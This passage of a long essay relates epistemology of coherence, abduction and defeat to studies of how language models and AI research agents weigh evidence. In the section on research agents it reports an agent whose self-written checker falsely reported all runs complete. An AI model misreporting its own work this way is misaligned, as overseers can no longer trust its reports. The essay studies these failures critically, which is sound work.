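Each link makes a story fit together better, but it also adds something that could be false. In 1994, the philosophers Peter Klein and Ted Warfield used this to argue that more coherent beliefs are not thereby more likely to be true. *On Behalf of the Coherentist* (Merricks, 1995) quotes their example. A detective believes that Mr Dunnit had a motive for a murder and that several credible witnesses say they saw him commit it. Another credible witness says she saw him two hundred miles away at the time, so the detective's beliefs fit together badly. She then finds good evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin, whom the alibi witness mistook for him. Adding the twin to her beliefs makes them more coherent.

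It also makes them less likely to be true as a whole. For any two claims,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

and the last term is less than 1 unless A makes B certain. Nothing the detective believed before made it certain that Dunnit had a twin, so the larger set has a lower probability than the smaller one.

A story becomes less likely to be entirely right with each uncertain link added. Suppose it has four links, each with an independent 80% chance of being right. The chance that all four are right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, so the story probably contains a mistake even though each link is probably right. If the links tended to be right or wrong together, the chance would be higher, up to 80%.

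This argument is much simpler than the impossibility theorems, and it seems to prove too much. If justification had to make a whole set of beliefs more likely to be free of error, nobody could become better justified by learning something new and uncertain. Merricks replies that we want true beliefs, and that somebody who only wanted to avoid false ones should believe almost nothing. He would therefore ask whether the belief that Dunnit is guilty becomes more likely to be true, which it does.

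Both sides can be right, as in this example with made-up numbers, which treats the motive and the witnesses' statements as certain. Before the detective learns about the twin, she thinks guilt is 50% likely. Afterwards she is 90% sure the twin exists, and she thinks guilt is 90% likely if he does and 50% likely if he doesn't.

| Claim | Before the evidence of a twin | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Dunnit is guilty | 0.50 | 0.86 |
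| Dunnit is guilty and the alibi witness saw his twin | Near 0 | 0.81 |

Klein and Warfield compare the two figures in the last column, where the longer story is less probable. Merricks compares the two figures for guilt, which rises from 0.50 to 0.86. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Luc Bovens and Erik Olsson reply that each set of beliefs should be judged on the evidence available for it. By that standard, the probability of the whole story rises too, from 0.50 for the detective's original version to 0.81 for her longer one. Charles Cross, in *Coherence and truth conducive justification* (1999), also accepted the point about joint probability but denied that it counts against BonJour's theory.

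Merricks is right about what to measure, but his reply does little to support the story about Merabet. Dunnit may be guilty even if he has no twin, because the eyewitnesses could be right and the alibi witness could have made some other mistake. But the argument that Merabet died first needs all its links. If a conclusion depends on four links that are jointly 41% likely to hold, and has a 10% chance of being true when they don't all hold, its probability is 0.41 + 0.59 × 0.1, or about 0.47. The central claim is then only slightly more probable than the whole story, which has a probability of 0.41.

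The detective had also found evidence for the twin. If she had only imagined him to reconcile her witnesses, her beliefs would have been just as coherent, but guilt would have been no more likely than before. Merricks's comparison takes the twin's existence as given, which the detective can do because she has evidence for it. The model had no evidence that everyone inside the building was still alive when Merabet met the attackers.

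Lydia McGrew, whose proposal the Encyclopedia also describes, would judge how well the evidence coheres in favour of a particular hypothesis by whether the pieces together raise its probability, with every piece contributing. The posts about Merabet could partly pass this test, because an officer who met the attackers early is more likely than an average victim to have died first. But if the posts raised the probability that he died first from one in twelve to one in three, the rumour would have real support and still probably be false, so they would not justify an answer of "true".

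### Supplying links well

When people read, they infer connections that the text doesn't state. If a novel says that a man heard the phone and stood up, readers assume he stood up to answer it. Investigators and scientists do the same with evidence. In an example from Hu and colleagues, an investigator infers a plane's rapid descent from altitude readings taken at different times. No single reading shows a descent, so she has to assume that they all come from the same aircraft. She can check that assumption, and it would be silly to reject the conclusion just because no one had reported it.

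The researchers also built similar feeds for 80 true claims. GPT-4.1-mini judged that a single post was enough to establish the claim in only 38.8% of these feeds. A reader who refused to draw conclusions from several posts together would therefore have had to withhold belief from most of the true claims.

Some inferred links follow strictly from the evidence. If one post says that a bridge closed before a siren sounded, and another says that the siren sounded before an evacuation, then the bridge closed before the evacuation. Hu and colleagues tested conclusions of this kind in artificial worlds where they controlled all the facts. Three models accepted between 96% and 100% of the conclusions that the posts established, including those that took several steps. The models can evidently combine reports, but this doesn't show that they can tell true conclusions from false ones, because the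 researchers don't report how often the models accepted false conclusions in these worlds.

Finding the most influential post also doesn't identify a bad link. Hu and colleagues measured how much each post influenced six models when shown alone, then deleted the most influential one from the full feed. This changed a verdict from true to false in 15.5% of the misleading feeds on average, compared with 4.8% for a random deletion, so some verdicts depended on particular posts. But the models' responses varied about as much from post to post in the artificial feeds whose conclusions were well supported. A post can strongly influence a model because it is decisive evidence or because it invites a bad guess.

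Some links in a story are observed, meaning they appear in the evidence, and the reader supplies others. A supplied link can be reasonable, but it needs its own support, and a reader who forgets that she supplied it will not look for any. Psychologists use the term "source monitoring" for keeping track of what came from outside and what came from one's own thinking. A careful analyst might have written that Merabet met the attackers early, and that he could have been the first victim if nobody had died before then. She would still have filled the gap, but her readers would know to check whether anyone had died earlier.

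The models' mistake is partly excusable because nobody told them that the posts had been selected to suggest the rumour. Someone who took the seven posts as a fair sample of the news might expect any earlier deaths to appear in them, so their absence would be weak evidence that there were none. Learning how the posts were selected would give her an undercutting defeater: the posts would have fitted the rumour whether or not it was true, so the fit would no longer be a reason to believe it.

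Hu and colleagues also tested a defence called Grounded Monitor. It uses GPT-4.1-mini to classify how each post bears on a claim, and raises an alarm when a feed strongly promotes the claim but no single post establishes it. The alarm went off for 91.1% of the misleading feeds, compared with 4.4% of feeds made from randomly chosen posts in chronological order. Each time the alarm went off, the model under test received a warning. The researchers also let the model answer "uncertain", which they counted as correct for a rumour and wrong for a true claim.

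With the monitor, four models judged 158 rumours and the 80 true claims more accurately. Accuracy rose by 11 to 29 percentage points on the original feeds and by 6 to 14 on new feeds with invented names, where it reached 68–77%. But a model that rejected every claim would have scored 66%, because two thirds of the claims were rumours. Most of the true claims also lacked a single post that established them, so the monitor probably flagged many of them too. Some of the improvement may therefore come from general caution. Hu and colleagues say that future tests should separate this effect from better checking of evidence.

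They suggest extending the monitor to conclusions that rest on several posts. It would list the premises a conclusion needs and match each to its source. For the rumour about Merabet, it would find no post supporting the premise that nobody had died before him.

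## AI scientists that settle on the wrong cause

The models that read about Charlie Hebdo had only the posts that somebody had chosen for them. Scientists can run experiments to fill gaps in their evidence, and developers now build AI agents, which are models that use tools over many steps, to do the same. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents that choose their own experiments find the right cause.

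The researchers built 60 artificial organisms. Each is a simulated network of 20 genes that raise or lower one another's activity. Three outside signals feed into the network, and it produces three measurable traits, or phenotypes. The names are invented, such as G008 and burst-Y, so an agent can't recall the answer from what it has read about biology. The researchers planted one fault in each organism, either a gene stuck at high or low activity or a signal that never turns off. The fault pushes at least one phenotype out of its healthy range.

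The agent can't see the network. It can run up to 31 experiments, in which it can raise, lower or block genes and switch on signals. After each experiment, it reads the three phenotypes. It then predicts the results of some new interventions, names the fault, and then tries a repair. It can't change its diagnosis afterwards, so it can't find a repair by luck and then name the repaired gene as the cause.

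The table gives average scores on the 20 organisms of medium difficulty. An agent got half marks if it named the right gene but the wrong kind of fault.

| Agent | Diagnosis | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 25% | 65% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 20% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 20% | 90% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 7.5% | 10% |
| Simple program that blocks each gene once | 10% | 70% |
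| No intervention | – | 15% |

None of these models is among today's strongest, but every one repaired more organisms than it correctly diagnosed. Part of the gap comes from the task, because only one of 43 possible faults (20 genes stuck high or low, plus three signals) is right, while several interventions may repair the same organism. If a gene stuck high overexcites a second gene, and the second gene raises a phenotype, then blocking the second gene lowers the phenotype even though the fault is in the first. This is how a simple program with almost no ability to diagnose could score 70% on repair.

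The two Claude models repaired every organism in this set, including the ones they had misdiagnosed. For these models, a successful repair was as probable after a wrong diagnosis as after a right one (a likelihood ratio of 1), so it was no evidence that the diagnosis was right. Treating it as confirmation would be the same mistake as that of the woman who still believes in rain after she hears about the lorry.

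### Evidence collected and not used

Running too few experiments does not seem to explain the wrong diagnoses, because models did no better in sessions where they ran more. Sessions with more experiments than that model's median ended in a correct diagnosis 26% of the time, and sessions with fewer did so 29% of the time. Across models, those that explored more did tend to diagnose better. Opus 4.6 averaged 24 experiments per session and GPT-4o only seven.

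The evidence needed to identify the real fault was also usually available. Because Gogleva and colleagues knew each network, they could simulate every possible fault and see which experiments would distinguish it from the real one. In 14 organisms, only the real fault fitted the initial symptoms. In 39, other faults fitted too, but the available experiments could rule them out. Only seven organisms had another fault that no available experiment could rule out.

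An experiment counts as discriminating if it would turn out differently under the true fault than under one of these rivals. Agents chose such experiments 24.1% of the time, against 19.2% for random choice. Even so, in 91% of sessions on organisms where rivals could be told apart, agents had run at least one discriminating experiment before committing to a cause, usually with many experiments still to come. They were right in only 30% of those sessions.

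The 91% figure overstates the evidence the agents had. Organisms with rivals have 2.3 of them on average, but a session counts toward the 91% if one experiment excludes just one rival. In 15 of the 39 organisms, no single experiment excludes every rival. The researchers also used the network's wiring, which the agents didn't have, to work out which experiments exclude rivals.

In one session, the agent suspected a fault in G008 and tested for it in three ways. Each result was closer to the value expected from the true fault than to the value expected from a fault in G008, but none was decisive by the researchers' threshold. Fourteen experiments later, the agent wrongly diagnosed a fault in G008. It then ran one more experiment, in which a phenotype measured 0.60 where a fault in G008 should have given 0.79. This result was decisive evidence against G008, but the diagnosis was already final,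 and the agent went on to repair the organism.

Agents named the fault correctly in 71% of sessions where they had pushed the faulty component both up and down, compared with 4% where they had pushed it in only one direction. In the 108 sessions where they never touched the faulty component, they were never right. Testing both directions is informative because a gene stuck high should barely react when the agent raises it but react strongly when the agent blocks it. However, an agent that already suspects the right gene is also more likely to test it both ways, which may explain part of the gap. Agents could also switch signals on but not off, so no session with a faulty signal could count as testing both directions.

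### Taking the help away

To find out which step fails, Gogleva and colleagues gave the models less and less help with the same kind of evidence. The later tests used real experimental records from 43 organisms. Opus 4.6 had collected nearly all of these records, and the researchers cut each one off just before the diagnosis.

| Test | What the model receives | Correct, across seven models |
|---|---|---|
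| 1 | One decisive result, two candidate faults and what each predicts | 97–100% |
| 2 | The same, with one candidate as its current hypothesis | 94–100% when it should switch, 74–100% when it should stay |
| 3a | A whole record, two candidates and what each predicts for every experiment | 88–100% |
| 3b | A whole record and two candidates | 51–74% |
| 3c | A whole record | 37–77% |
| Live | Its own experiments on the same organisms | 9–58% |

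The big drop comes between 3a and 3b, when the models have to work out for themselves what each fault would cause. Gogleva and colleagues conclude that models can interpret decisive evidence and find it in a long record, but can't derive the predictions that make it decisive. Their claim about finding the evidence is slightly too strong, because a model in 3a doesn't have to find the one decisive line. It can see which set of predictions matches more of the record. Among the lines where the two sets clearly differed, 174 favoured the true fault and six favoured its rival.

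The second half is mostly right, and the drop is in one respect worse than it looks, because picking between two candidates at random gets 50%, so several of the scores in 3b are no better than guessing. Yet the same models did far better than chance in 3c, where a random guess would be right about 2% of the time. Qwen 3.5 named the fault unaided in 77% of records. If it had picked the right candidate for those records in 3b and guessed on the rest, it should have scored about 88%, but it got 53%.

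So models must be able to find a fault without comparing what two rival explanations predict. They may look for a gene that reacts in one direction and not in the other. When Qwen had to choose between two named candidates, it seems to have stopped using whatever method had worked. The 1,024-token cap on replies may have made matters worse, since simulating a network of 20 genes in words takes space. It is therefore safer to conclude that Qwen did not derive the predictions in a short reply than that it cannot derive them.

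Models also often failed to recognise when a result didn't favour either candidate. In 43 versions of the first test, the two faults predicted almost the same reading, so the correct answer was "undetermined". The models gave that answer only 30% to 53% of the time and otherwise usually picked the fault whose prediction was numerically closer to the reading. When they had a current hypothesis, they abandoned it over such a result in 5 to 13 of the 43 cases.

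The quality of the record matters as well. GPT-4o diagnosed 9% of these organisms from its own experiments and 37% from the Opus records.

### What other agents did with their results

With an artificial organism, researchers can compare each step with a known truth. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) covers tasks closer to laboratory work, with more than 25,000 runs across eight domains. Some tasks were routine, such as setting up a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses, such as identifying unknown metal ions in a solution by adding reagents, checking the acidity and holding samples in a flame. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B.

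For a sample of these runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the three models being tested, labelled each step in the agent's written trace as a hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgement, update or commitment. It then marked which steps referred to which, and the researchers counted patterns in the resulting graphs. On 25 traces that people also labelled, the model agreed with them 95.7% of the time, slightly more often than the people agreed with one another.

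In 68% of the traces, the agent gathered a result and then did not use it. In 71% it never updated a belief, and in 26% it revised one after a refutation. In 53% the agent left at least one hypothesis untested, and in only 7% did it run several independent tests of the same hypothesis.

These rates are hard to interpret. A long trace can count toward the 68% because of a single neglected result, and agents neglected results most often in the routine tasks (82%), where they performed best. An agent whose first hypothesis is correct has no reason to change it, so the 71% combines cases where the agent was right from the start with cases where it should have changed its hypothesis but didn't. Judging how agents respond to refutation would require knowing how often their hypotheses were refuted. The labels also cover only what the agent wrote, and a result can influence an answer without being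 mentioned. The 60% rate of neglected evidence in the hypothesis-driven tasks is still a bad sign, because the answers in those tasks are supposed to depend on the evidence.

Ríos-García and colleagues also tried giving the agents part of a successful run to start from. In routine tasks, one or two good steps were enough. In identifying molecules or ions, the agents improved only when the run they were given was nearly complete, with most of the reasoning already done. The researchers conclude that the process these agents use can't justify their results. That is a fair conclusion about the agents, but a chemist who confirms the ion with her own test is justified in accepting the result regardless of how the agent reached it.

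Newer agents have a related weakness. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave nine agents, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, 15 research directions that scientists had proposed as follow-ups to existing papers. The agents wrote 135 papers, and none met all the scientists' conditions. The standard was strict, since a paper failed if it missed a single item, and GPT-6-Astra passed 98% of the items on honesty and traceable results.

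The researchers read the logs of 64 submissions and found what they call lenient self-verification in 58. In these, the agent had treated a limited check as proof that the work was complete, or had accepted a result despite evidence against it. Claude Fable 5, for instance, planned to run four families of experiments at two settings but wrote a launch script that covered only one. It then wrote a program to check for missing runs, using the script's list instead of the original plan. The program therefore couldn't detect runs that the script had left out, and it reported that all 41 runs were complete although four planned experiments had never started.

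### Lovely explanations and likely ones

Diagnosing a hidden fault from its effects is a standard example of inference to the best explanation, so Lipton's distinction between lovely and likely explanations applies to it. People want the most likely explanation, but a rule to infer the most likely one wouldn't help them find it. Lipton compared this to saying that great chefs prepare the tastiest meals, in a passage quoted in the course notes *Inference to the Best Explanation*.

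He therefore proposed that people use loveliness as a guide to likeliness. *Inference to the best explanation and the new size elitism* (Elliott, 2021) quotes his view that the explanation that would give the deepest understanding if true is also the likeliest to be true. The rule is informative because people can often tell how much a hypothesis would explain before they know whether it is true. For the same reason, it can mislead them in predictable ways. In experiments by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people sometimes grossly overrated the probability of simpler explanations.

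G008 was an appealing explanation because a fault in that one gene would have accounted for the symptoms, and the successful repair would have seemed to complete it.

Dalal, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models*, tried to turn such qualities into a score. Their system, IBE-Eval, rates a model's explanation on consistency (whether the conclusion follows when a program rewrites the explanation as a formal proof), parsimony (how few steps and new concepts it needs), coherence (how strongly its steps support one another) and uncertainty (how much it hedges). Given competing explanations for everyday cause-and-effect questions, IBE-Eval picked the right one up to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

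That result suggests that loveliness tracks truth to some extent when the subject is familiar. A model that has to defend an unlikely cause of an everyday event may need extra assumptions or more hedging. But IBE-Eval uses only the text of an explanation and never compares it with an observation. In an invented network, a false account based on G008 could be as consistent, short and confident as the true one. The later studies of scientific agents use more than the text. Gogleva and colleagues compare the explanation with a fault they planted, and Ríos-García and colleagues examine how it connects to the evidence the agent collected.

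### The best of a bad lot

Even a very appealing explanation may be only the best of a bad lot. Van Fraassen argued in 1989 that anyone who believes the best candidate is probably true must already believe that the truth is probably among the candidates they have thought of.

Dellsén's *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* adapts an example from van Fraassen. A man hears scratching and the patter of little feet in his wall, and his cheese disappears. He considers three explanations: somebody is playing an elaborate prank, he is both hallucinating and losing his memory, or the cheese has come to life. The prank is the best of the three, but he shouldn't believe it, because he hasn't thought of a mouse.

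Lipton's simplest answer was to require that the best explanation also be good enough in itself. This deals with the living cheese but not with every bad lot. *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations* (Davey, 2024) gives the example of someone who finds a mess in the kitchen and, being angry with one of his two flatmates, suspects only that one. The accusation is plausible, since flatmates do make messes, but it is unjustified because on calm reflection he would see that the other flatmate is just as likely to be guilty.

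Lipton also pointed out that any hypothesis and its negation cover all the possibilities. If people can compare "a burglar broke in" with "no burglar broke in", one of the options they consider must be true. Dellsén replies that the second statement explains neither the broken lock nor the missing valuables, so the burglar hypothesis would win automatically, as would any explanation compared with its own negation.

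Lipton's most ambitious argument was that the objection undermines itself. Van Fraassen grants that scientists rank theories reliably. Lipton replies that they use background theories to do this, so the background theories must be roughly true. Scientists also found those theories by thinking up candidates and ranking them, so they must be good at thinking up true theories. Dellsén finds an ambiguity in "reliably". If it means that scientists rank theories according to their evidence, their background theories could still be false, because evidence can mislead. If it means that they rank theories according to closeness to the truth, van Fraassen never granted that claim, and it is false. For decades, geologists had good evidence against continental drift, even though it was closer to the truth than the view they held.

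Schupbach (2013), in *Is the Bad Lot Objection Just Misguided?*, instead defends the rule by arguing that a bad lot of hypotheses is a defect in the inputs, not in the form of the inference. Any form of inference can give bad results from bad inputs. Modus ponens, which takes us from "if p then q" and "p" to "q", can lead to false conclusions when its premises are false, and nobody thinks that this discredits it.

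The comparison fails because modus ponens leads to a false conclusion only when at least one premise is false. In Dellsén's example, the conclusion is improbable even though every premise is true, because the man does hear scratching and the prank is the best of the explanations he has considered. Schupbach could add a premise saying that one of the explanations considered is true. The inference would then be much better, but the man would need a reason to believe the new premise, which is what van Fraassen was asking for.

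Davey's reply is the most successful of these, because he changes the rule. He holds that a person is justified in believing an explanation when she is justified in believing two things about it:

1. It is the best of all the explanations easily available to her, including those she would think of with a little care or could get by asking an expert.
2. It would remain the best if inquiry were free to continue.

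The first condition excludes the angry flatmate and the man who forgot about mice. The second covers harder cases, where even careful people know too little. Suppose someone searches a vast, unfamiliar forest for Bigfoot and finds nothing. The best explanation may be that no Bigfoot lives there. But if she keeps being surprised by what she finds in the forest, she has no reason to expect that explanation to stay the best as she learns more, so she shouldn't believe it yet.

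The detective can meet the second condition without listing every possible rival. Davey borrows the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test, one that a hypothesis would very probably fail if it were false. One measurement can rule out every suspect over six feet tall, including those she has never heard of.

This version survives the bad-lot objection but is hard to satisfy. Davey raises the worry that anyone with enough evidence to meet the second condition may already have enough to believe the hypothesis directly, which would make inference to the best explanation redundant. He also accepts the odd consequence that if an asteroid destroyed the forest, the searcher could more easily be justified in thinking that Bigfoot had never lived there, since no further search could change her conclusion. It is hard to see why losing the chance to gather more evidence should strengthen her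 case.

Theo Kuipers's more modest rule also survives. It lets us conclude only that the best available hypothesis is closer to the truth than the others on the list. The man with the missing cheese could accept that the prank explanation is closer to the truth than the others without believing that a prank took place.

### Where an investigation fails

An agent that looks for a cause has to generate the true hypothesis, work out what it and its rivals predict, and use the result to choose between them. In terms of Bayes' rule, the first step determines which hypotheses get any prior probability, the second supplies the likelihoods, and the third multiplies the priors by the likelihoods. An error in any of these steps can lead to a wrong diagnosis, and the final answer alone won't show which step failed.

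In the artificial organisms, no agent had to start with a bad lot, because the instructions said that there was exactly one fault and listed the three kinds it could be. The true hypothesis was therefore always on a list of at most 43, and a careful agent could try to rule out all the others. Bird, in *Eliminative Abduction*, calls this "Holmesian inference" and says it happens in the best cases of inference to the best explanation. Agents could still make a bad lot for themselves. GPT-4o never touched the faulty component in 43 of its 60 sessions and got none of those right. This is more like the angry flatmate than the forest, since the missing candidate was easily available. Opus 4.6 overlooked the faulty component in only three of its 60 sessions, so most of its failures had other causes.

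Identifying an unknown molecule is different, because there are far too many possible structures to list. Van Fraassen's objection applies in full here, and an agent that tests only its first idea has no reason to think the true structure is among the candidates it has considered.

The philosophical debate deals less with deriving predictions, the step on which the models did worst. Van Fraassen and his critics mostly assume that a person can tell what each of her hypotheses would explain. A model that can't work out that a fault in G008 would give 0.79 can't tell that a reading of 0.60 counts against that hypothesis. It can still compare rivals, but only by how lovely they are, that is, how simple, familiar or coherent. Listing more hypotheses won't help such a model, but a program that computes the predictions might, since the same models chose well when they had the predictions.

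The AI scientists used the result well when it was decisive and they were given the predictions, but badly when they should have left the odds unchanged.

Davey's second condition also explains what was wrong with the G008 diagnosis when the agent made it. One more experiment would have been enough to show that it wasn't the best explanation. The agent had about ten experiments left in its budget, and before committing to the diagnosis it could have looked for the one most likely to disprove it. Few agents had too little budget left to do this. On average, Opus 4.6 used 84% of its budget and GPT-4o used 28%.

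### Whether models reason abductively at all

Floridi and colleagues argue in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) that models only appear to reason abductively, which would call the comparison with human inference into question. On their account, a model produces text from learned patterns, and the text looks like abduction because the training data contains a great deal of human abductive reasoning. The model doesn't grasp truth and can't verify what it proposes, so people should treat its explanations as suggestions to check.

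This is sound practical advice, and some of the experimental results fit it. A system that had learned what diagnoses sound like, but not how to work one out, might well choose a side when the evidence favours neither, or fail to say what a rival fault would cause. It might also write a checker that looks plausible but doesn't test what it should.

But the argument doesn't fully support its conclusion. Learned patterns can include ways of reasoning, and medical students also learn to diagnose from other people's examples. The claim that models can't verify anything doesn't fit agents that run experiments, even if they often use the results poorly. The invented organisms provide stronger evidence against the argument. Models couldn't have learned from training text which gene was faulty in them, yet all seven models, given only the record of experiments, named the right fault far more often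 than they could have by guessing. In a companion study of 320 sessions, replacing the invented names with real human gene names made no difference to the results.

Those answers must have depended on the experimental results, because nothing else in the prompt distinguished the faulty gene from the other 19. The descriptions of missing X-rays lacked this kind of grounding. But using the results doesn't show that the models compared explanations the way a good scientist would, and their scores when choosing between two rival explanations suggest that they often didn't. Floridi and colleagues are right that an explanation can read like abduction when none took place. Researchers can test whether any took place in a given case by changing the evidence and checking how the answer responds.

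## Whether models drop a conclusion when its support is withdrawn

When someone loses one reason for a conclusion, whether they should give it up depends on what the rest of their evidence supports. For example, when the woman with the wet street learns about the cleaning lorry, she should usually stop believing that it rained. But if she has also seen ten millimetres of water in her neighbour's rain gauge, she should go on believing it.

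Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested this on ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Each model first answered a question from a set of facts and rules. The researchers then withdrew one or more of the facts or rules and asked the question again, leaving the earlier exchange in view. Withdrawing a statement doesn't assert its opposite, so the correct second answer is whatever follows from the remaining facts and rules. In half of the cases, the correct answer stays the same.

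### One withdrawn premise

In one item, the model has to choose between candidates S, U and X. The rule is to choose whoever has priority, or the highest scorer if nobody does. S has priority at first, so S is the right choice. The researchers then withdraw the statement that S has priority. They gave the models two versions, which differ only in the scores:

| | Answer should stay | Answer should change |
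|---|---|---|
| Score of S | 837 | 774 |
| Score of X | 774 | 837 |
| Score of U | 701 | 701 |
| Correct choice before the withdrawal | S | S |
| Correct choice after it | S | X |

Park and colleagues reproduce the answers of two Qwen3 models, two Gemma 3 models, and Llama 3.1 8B. All five chose S at first. When they had to reply with one letter after the withdrawal, all five chose X in both versions. When they could write a short reason first, the two Qwen models compared all three scores and correctly kept S. The Gemma models stated that the highest score now determined the choice, then wrote that X had the highest score at 774. They seem to have dropped S from the comparison when its priority was withdrawn. Llama restated the rule and chose X without comparing any scores.

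The researchers picked this item because many models failed it, so they do worse on it than they do in general. It also shows why a test needs both versions, because when the answer should change, a model that simply abandons S will look as if it has reconsidered the evidence.

The table gives average accuracy for all ten models on four kinds of task. "Brief reasoning" means the model wrote a short reason before its second answer.

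| Task | Before the withdrawal | Should stay: answer only | Should stay: brief reasoning | Should change: answer only | Should change: brief reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100% | 47% | 75% | 93% | 92% |
| Tracking where people are | 76% | 65% | 80% | 56% | 80% |
| Logic (FOLIO) | 63% | 31% | 54% | 81% | 81% |
| Logic (ProofWriter) | 53% | 29% | 41% | 42% | 58% |

On three of the four tasks, the models' main failure was dropping answers that still had support. Accuracy at choosing a candidate averaged 47%, but three models were right less than 6% of the time and three at least 89% of the time. On FOLIO, when the answer should change, the models did better after the withdrawal than before it. The correct new answer in those cases is always "unknown", so a habit of answering "unknown" after any withdrawal would explain both the 81% and the 31%.

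Tracking people's locations was the exception. If Mary moved to the kitchen and then to the garden, and the second report is withdrawn, she is in the kitchen. Without reasoning, models got cases like this, where the answer should change, wrong more often than cases where it should stay the same. Some models may have still answered "garden", though a wrong answer could also name another room.

The models made a different mistake on a ProofWriter item. Its evidence includes the statements that a bald eagle is big, that it is blue, and that if it is big then it is blue. After the researchers withdrew the statement that the eagle is blue, that conclusion still followed from the other two. All five models missed this when they wrote a brief reason. Two answered "unknown", and three answered "false", treating a lack of support as evidence against the conclusion.

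Telling the models to judge from the remaining evidence helped little. In five of the ten models, it raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 percentage points when the answer should not change and the models gave no reasoning. None of the ten models is among today's leading systems, which may do much better on items this simple.

### Pollock's account of defeat

Withdrawing a premise removes a reason for a belief, whereas a defeater, in John Pollock's theory, leaves the reason in place but adds information that stops it from justifying the belief. Pollock starts from prima facie reasons, which can justify a belief but which further information can defeat. For example, an object's looking red is a prima facie reason to believe that it is red. If M is a prima facie reason to believe Q, a defeater is a claim D that is consistent with M but, combined with M, gives no reason to believe Q.

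Suppose someone concludes that an object is red because it looks red. A trustworthy friend's statement that the object is white would be a rebutting defeater. Pollock defines an undercutting defeater as a reason to doubt that the evidence would hold only if the conclusion were true. His example is a red light shining on the object, which would make it look red whatever its colour.

Whether one reason overturns another also depends on their strength. A weak reason to think the object white doesn't overturn a strong reason to think it red. Pollock held that an argument is only as strong as its weakest link.

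Defeaters can themselves be defeated, so Pollock needed a rule for which arguments survive. In his 1987 version, every argument starts "in" at level 0. At each later level, an argument is in if no argument that was in at the previous level defeats it. A conclusion is warranted if some argument for it stays in from some level onward.

| Argument | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
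| The street is wet, so it rained | In | Out | In |
| A cleaning lorry passed, so the wet street doesn't show that it rained | In | Out | Out |
| The lorry was sweeping without water, so it didn't wet the street | In | In | In |

The first argument goes out at level 1 because the second was in at level 0. The third argument defeats the second at level 1 too, so the first comes back in at level 2 and stays in. If two equally good rain gauges disagree, the arguments from them go out together at level 1, return together at level 2, and keep alternating. The woman should then accept neither reading. Pollock later revised the rule, but it still gives the right results in simple cases like these.

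### Recognising a defeater and keeping the conclusion

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested how models respond to new facts that can overturn a conclusion. It used 900 conversations in which facts arrive one at a time and a program works out the correct answer after each one. The rules are defaults, for example that tools are generally made of titanium, and the subjects have invented names such as "Zibber", so a model can't rely on what it knows about real objects. A fact about a specific category overrides one about a more general category. If two arguments conflict and neither overrides the other, the correct answer is "unknown".

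They tested nine models, one of them both with and without extended thinking. To measure bias, they looked at turns where the model had just answered "yes" and compared its accuracy after a strengthening update with its accuracy after a weakening one. In conversations built from chains of default rules, they also asked whether each update strengthened the hypothesis, weakened it or had no effect. The table shows six of the ten results for those conversations.

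| Model | Right answer after a strengthening update | Right answer after a weakening update | Called the weakening update "weakening" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97% | 4% | 64% |
| GPT-5-mini | 87% | 20% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70% | 15% | 85% |
| Qwen3-32B | 98% | 31% | 80% |
| Qwen3-32B with extended thinking | 88% | 87% | 71% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99% | 91% | 97% |

GPT-5-mini recognised 95% of the updates that weakened the hypothesis but gave the right answer after only 20% of them. So after at least 75% of these updates, it recognised the weakening but still failed to revise its answer correctly. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figure is at least 70%. Scientific agents that collect a decisive result and then ignore it may have a similar fault.

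Sadhu and colleagues call the gap between the first two columns confirmation bias, but it could also arise because models tend to repeat their previous answer. A model that has just answered "yes" can usually be right by repeating itself after a strengthening update, but not after a weakening one. The figures don't show whether a model weighs the two kinds of evidence differently or hardly weighs either.

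Models that answer both "weakened" and "yes" aren't necessarily contradicting themselves, because in everyday English evidence can weaken a conclusion and still leave it well supported. DERELAB counts an update that doesn't change the verdict as having no effect, so a weakening update always changes the verdict, but the instructions don't explain this. The "yes" would still be wrong under the rules the model received.

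The models normally said whether the evidence supported the hypothesis before they classified the update. When the researchers reversed this order for six models, five recognised fewer weakening updates. Gemma 4 31B's recognition rate fell from 97% to 26%. In the original order, it had usually answered "no" correctly before classifying the update, which makes "weakening" an easy label to choose. GPT-5-mini had usually answered wrongly first, so this explanation fits it less well, but the researchers didn't test it or Llama 3.1 70B in the reversed order. The failure to revise was about as large or larger in the reversed order for all six models.

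Extended thinking almost removed the gap for Qwen3-32B, but it doesn't do so for every model, since GPT-5-mini is also a reasoning model and still shows the gap. When properties passed down a hierarchy of categories, however, 99.7% of GPT-5-mini's answers were right after weakening updates. Its errors seem to come from particular kinds of defeat, such as exceptions to a rule or conflicts between more and less reliable sources.

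### Finding where the support fails

*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) tests reasoning about arguments through twelve separate tasks, which can show where a model goes wrong. Its 1,440 problems are built from symbolic arguments that attack and defend one another. As in Pollock's theory, an attack can rebut a conclusion or undercut an inference. It can also undermine an argument by denying one of its premises. The tasks include finding the full support for a claim, working out which claims stand, and changing the arguments so that a chosen claim falls. A program computes which arguments survive and checks the model's answers against the result.

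Gemini 3.8 Flash did best of the 18 models, fully solving 82% of the problems. It was close to perfect on several tasks, but it fully solved only 57.5% of the problems that asked where the support for a failed claim breaks down and which defeaters are responsible. With partial credit, it scored 93.6 out of 100 on that task, so when it didn't fully solve a problem, it usually still got most of the answer right.

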